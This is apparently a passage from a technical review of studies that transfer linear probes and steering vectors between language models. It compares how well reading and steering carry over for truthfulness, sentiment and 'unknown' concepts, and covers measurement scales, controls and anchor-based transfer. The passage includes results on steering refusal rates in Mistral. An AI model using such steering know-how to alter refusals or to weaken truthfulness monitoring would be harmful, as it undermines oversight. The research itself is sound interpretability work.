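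The separation matters more for truthfulness than for sentiment. The best truthfulness probe steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. Geometry explains most of this shortfall. Suppose a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the mean difference, and the budget allows an edit 1.4 times as long. If only the part along the mean difference changes the behaviour, the edit has 0.3 × 1.4, or 42%, of the mean difference's effect. With the measured cosines and lengths, this calculation correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six combinations.

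Gemma is an extreme case. Its own mean-difference vectors hardly detect the two concepts, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63, yet they steer both. Most of each vector's length evidently lies along directions that have little to do with its concept.

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27 to 56% better. Much of this gain came from a mismatch between the texts used to compute the directions and those used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker computed the probe and the mean difference from the last token of up to 120 words of a review, but began the edit after a 24-word opening and the added phrase. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

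A likely reason is that the original mean difference contained features of the end of a long review that didn't help where the edit was made. The intermediate direction may have removed some of them. In Llama, the mean difference from matched texts had a larger effect than the original (1.04 compared with 0.85) with half the side effect, which left less to improve. In Qwen, matching the texts didn't make the mean difference more efficient, and part of the gain remained. The matched texts were also much shorter, so length could have contributed. The two peaks were still separate in all six combinations.

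### The transfer results

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used one rule to transfer probes and another to transfer steering vectors. The table gives each transferred probe or vector's performance as a percentage of the native one's, after subtracting 0.5 from each AUROC. The third concept, "unknown", is explained below.

| Source to target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering | "Unknown": probe | "Unknown": steering |
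|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% | 92% | 40% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% | 89% | 30% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% | 95% | 32% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% | 96% | 79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, probes kept 81 to 91% and mean differences kept 44 to 93%. Probes kept more in 11 of the 12 cases.

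This result is much less decisive than it looks by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. They counted a concept as shared for probing but not for steering if the probe kept at least 80% and the steering vector kept less than 50%. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma met both conditions. Two sentiment cases, both into Qwen, counted as shared for both uses, and the other nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between 50% and 80%. The thresholds are round numbers, so a steering ratio of 54% isn't meaningfully different from one of 49%, but Sadeghi and Becker describe the result only as a tendency.

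The 12 cases also come from just three models. If the cases were independent and either tool was equally likely to do better, probes would do better in at least 11 cases about 0.3% of the time. But each model is involved in eight of the 12, so a peculiarity of one model, such as Gemma's mean difference, could affect most of the results.

### A concept that depends on the model

Whether a question is beyond a model's knowledge depends on the model, while whether a review is happy or sad does not. This makes "unknown" closer than sentiment to what a safety monitor has to detect. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions, took one standard answer and five random samples, and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six was correct. The models could reply "I don't know", and such replies made up 68 to 92% of the standard answers to "unknown" questions. The label therefore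 mostly separates questions that a model declines from questions it can get right.

Carried probes kept 89 to 96% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. The two models in a pair agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), so the carried probe may be detecting something about the target model itself. Running the source model with its own probe on the same questions would test this.

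Probes transferred into Qwen were worse than its native probe at separating uncertain errors, where the wrong answer kept changing between samples, from confident ones. The native probe flagged uncertain errors 32 percentage points more often than confident ones, but for the transferred probes the difference was only 15 and 18 points. In Llama and Gemma, transferred probes separated the two kinds of error about as well as native ones, or better.

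Steering towards "unknown" should make a model decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. Each model's own mean-difference vector raised the rate of "I don't know" on uncertain errors, by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Vectors carried over from another model achieved 30 to 79% of those gains, a smaller share than the probe retained in all six cases. Four of the six would meet the criteria for a concept shared only for probing, though Sadeghi and Becker set no hypothesis for this comparison in advance.

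### Why the percentages are not in the same unit

AUROC can't go above 1, so a good probe can lose much of its signal and still keep most of its score. In the earlier AUROC formula for Gaussian classes, the signal is the gap between the average scores relative to their spread. This ratio is d-prime, and inverting the formula gives

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}).$$

Suppose a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.66. A carried probe with half that separation has a $d'$ of 1.33 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its above-chance AUROC is 0.33, compared with 0.47 for the native probe, so it appears to keep 70% of the native performance. A steering vector with half the native effect keeps only 50%, so the probe appears to carry over better even though both have lost half their signal.

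When Sadeghi and Becker recomputed their results with $d'$, probes kept 65 to 79% for truthfulness and sentiment. They stayed ahead of steering in 9 of 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness and three of six for sentiment. Steering was ahead for sentiment from Llama to Qwen (93% against 76%), from Llama to Gemma (72% against 66%) and from Gemma to Qwen (81% against 79%). For "unknown", where the native probes were further from the ceiling, carried probes kept 82 to 92% and stayed ahead in all six cases. The advantage for reading is therefore fairly clear for truthfulness and "unknown", but for sentiment it may be mostly due to the measurement scale.

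$d'$ is a better match for the steering measure because the two have similar formulas. With $g$ and $F$ as defined earlier for the later layers' response to an edit, they are

$$d' = \frac{w^{\top}\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{effect at fixed side effect} \propto \frac{g^{\top}v}{\sqrt{v^{\top}Fv}}.$$

Each score divides the wanted signal by a measure of unwanted variation or disturbance. For reading, that measure describes variation across texts, while for steering it describes changes in the model's predictions, so equal percentages would have different practical meanings. To match the native tool, a probe that keeps 60% must average over $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many independent texts. A small steering edit that keeps 60% can match it only with about 2.8 times the side effect. An operator might easily gather the extra texts but be unable to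 tolerate the extra disturbance.

The two ratios also have different zero points, because the probe ratio subtracts chance performance but the steering ratio doesn't subtract the effect of a random vector. This matters for "unknown", because almost any disturbance can make a model abandon an answer it was unsure of. In Qwen, Llama's vector raised abstention on uncertain errors by 12 points, and a random vector raised it by 9. Subtracting the random vector's effect from both the carried and the native results lowers Llama's share of the native effect from 40% to about 14%. Across all six cases, the same correction changes the range from 30–79% to roughly 14–71%. These are rough figures from one random direction per model, but they widen the gap between reading and steering, whereas $d'$ narrows it. For truthfulness and sentiment the correction is probably small, since a random edit is about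 as likely to lower the measure as to raise it.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses stricter controls. It tests directions mapped between models on both classification and steering, and compares each steering edit with a random vector, an orthogonal one, and one from the wrong layer or source, all of the same length. An effect counts as specific to the direction only if every control produces less than half that effect.

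### Which native vector, and at what strength?

The choice of native baseline can also change the ranking. Sadeghi and Becker carried the probe at whichever $\lambda$ worked best in the target, which takes labelled data to find, but always steered with the mean difference. When they carried a direction at $10\tau$ instead, its effect on sentiment was 63 to 85% of that of the target's own $10\tau$ direction. It was 79 to 120% of that of the target's own mean difference, which steered less well than the target's $10\tau$ direction.

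For truthfulness at $10\tau$, three of the six transferred vectors were about as strong as the target's own $10\tau$ direction, and the other three had 40 to 50% of its effect. The loss in steering therefore isn't fixed for a given pair of models. A fair comparison would choose the best probe and the best steering direction in the source, then compare each with the target's own best direction for the same use.

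A ratio at one strength can also mislead. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effects of the same steering vectors when a model was chatting and when it was working as an agent with tools. In all five cases that allowed the comparison, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. The experiment didn't test transfer between models, but the same problem can arise when vectors are transferred. If a transferred vector has the same maximum effect as the native one but needs twice the strength to reach it, it will look weaker than the native vector at low strengths but just as effective at high strengths.

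One remedy is to average over strengths. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) divides the area under the carried vector's curve of steering success against strength by the area under the native vector's curve. The result still depends on the range of strengths tested. In Pinto's data for Llama, the ratio was 0.97 for the areas and 1.11 at the highest strength.

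Sadeghi and Becker compare vectors at a fixed side effect, so a vector's arbitrary length doesn't affect the result. But they report transfer ratios at only one side-effect budget per target and concept, and that budget is small, at most 0.003 nats of divergence on neutral text. Plotting effect against side effect for both the carried and the native vector would show whether the loss from transfer grows or shrinks when steering is strong enough to change a model's answers. Their truthfulness measure doesn't show this, because an edit can narrow the gap between a false answer and the true one without changing which one the model ranks higher.

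### Using the wrong rule

The controls show how easily a faulty transfer could create a gap between reading and steering. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes with the forward map, which is the right rule for steering vectors but not for probes. In the four transfers into Gemma, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of the native above-chance AUROC, compared with 86 to 91% under the correct rule. In the other eight transfers they kept 62 to 87%, so the same mistake could ruin the result for one pair of models and go unnoticed for another.

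Moving the mean difference by the probe rule instead of the forward map weakened steering in all 12 cases. Vectors from Gemma kept only −13 to 7% of their effect, compared with 62 to 81% with the forward map. The probe rule preserves what a direction detects, and Gemma's mean difference detects very little. That vector could still steer Llama and Qwen well when moved by the forward map, because the forward map preserves the change a vector makes to a model's activations.

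Another control tested whether carried vectors resembled the target model's own. In ten cases, the carried mean difference was closer to the target's own than vectors built from shuffled labels were. The exceptions were the two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma, which had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but still had 72% and 70% of its effect. Both were positively aligned with Gemma's covariance-corrected sentiment directions, which leave out much of the irrelevant part of Gemma's mean difference.

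This is evidence against a strict version of the claim that intervention needs a close match. A transferred vector can point in a slightly different direction from the target model's own vector and still produce most of the steering effect, as long as it contains the part that affects the output.

### How much of the loss comes from the map?

The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance on held-out neutral sentences, but only 13 to 26% on truthfulness texts and 23 to 47% on sentiment texts. The steering loss may therefore come partly from the maps' poor fit to these texts, and fitting the maps on questions and reviews might reduce it. Consistent with this, steering transferred worse for truthfulness than for sentiment.

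Across pairs of models, however, a better fit didn't go with better steering. For truthfulness, the map from Llama to Gemma explained the most variance (26%) but gave the weakest steering (44%), while the map from Gemma to Qwen explained the least variance (13%) and gave the strongest steering (69%). Total variance is probably the wrong measure of the match, since a few very large coordinates could dominate it.

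The Procrustes control comes closer to varying the match itself. Sadeghi and Becker replaced the ridge maps with a more restricted map, a single rotation-like matrix for each pair, fitted on the same text. Probes transferred this way did about as well as before in 10 of the 12 cases. The exceptions were again the sentiment cases into Gemma, where probes kept 57% and 76% instead of 86% and 91%. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer through the rotation, so we can't tell whether steering would have suffered more, as the hypothesis predicts.

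### Reading and steering through 300 anchors

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, also tested both uses on the same model families, with a much coarser match. They used relative representations of each direction, with cosine similarities to 300 anchor prompts, and averaged these over four source models to get a shared direction $c$. To steer a fifth model, they added up its own anchor activations, weighted by the entries of $c$:

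$$v = \hat{A}^{\top}c.$$

Here each row of $\hat{A}$ is one anchor's activation in the target, centred and scaled to length 1. The resulting vector can use at most 300 of the target's several thousand dimensions.

Probes trained on the source models' similarities averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over ten concepts when the target was a Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi model. Some of these tasks were easy. For example, the toxicity probe had to distinguish toxic comments from news stories, which differ in genre as well as toxicity. The averages were lower for sentiment (0.88) and emotion (0.77), where both classes came from the same dataset.

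Steering worked through the same anchors. In Mistral, raising the steering strength from its most negative to its most positive value increased the refusal rate by 22 points on prompts like those used to find the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other sets. In some settings the transferred vector produced more refusals than Mistral's own. A coarse match was enough for strong steering, but Kim and Han compared the vectors at equal strength, not at equal levels of side effects, so the extra refusals could have come with more disruption.

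Reading also failed when the match was poor. Directions from Gemma-2 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.19 with those from the other families, compared with 0.79 among the other four. With Gemma-2 as the target, the average AUROC fell to 0.74, and accuracy at identifying which of the ten concepts a prompt belonged to was only 16%, compared with 10% for guessing. The anchor method may be responsible for much of this failure, since Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept at least 86% of their performance when transferred to Gemma-3 by regression. However, the two studies used different versions of Gemma.
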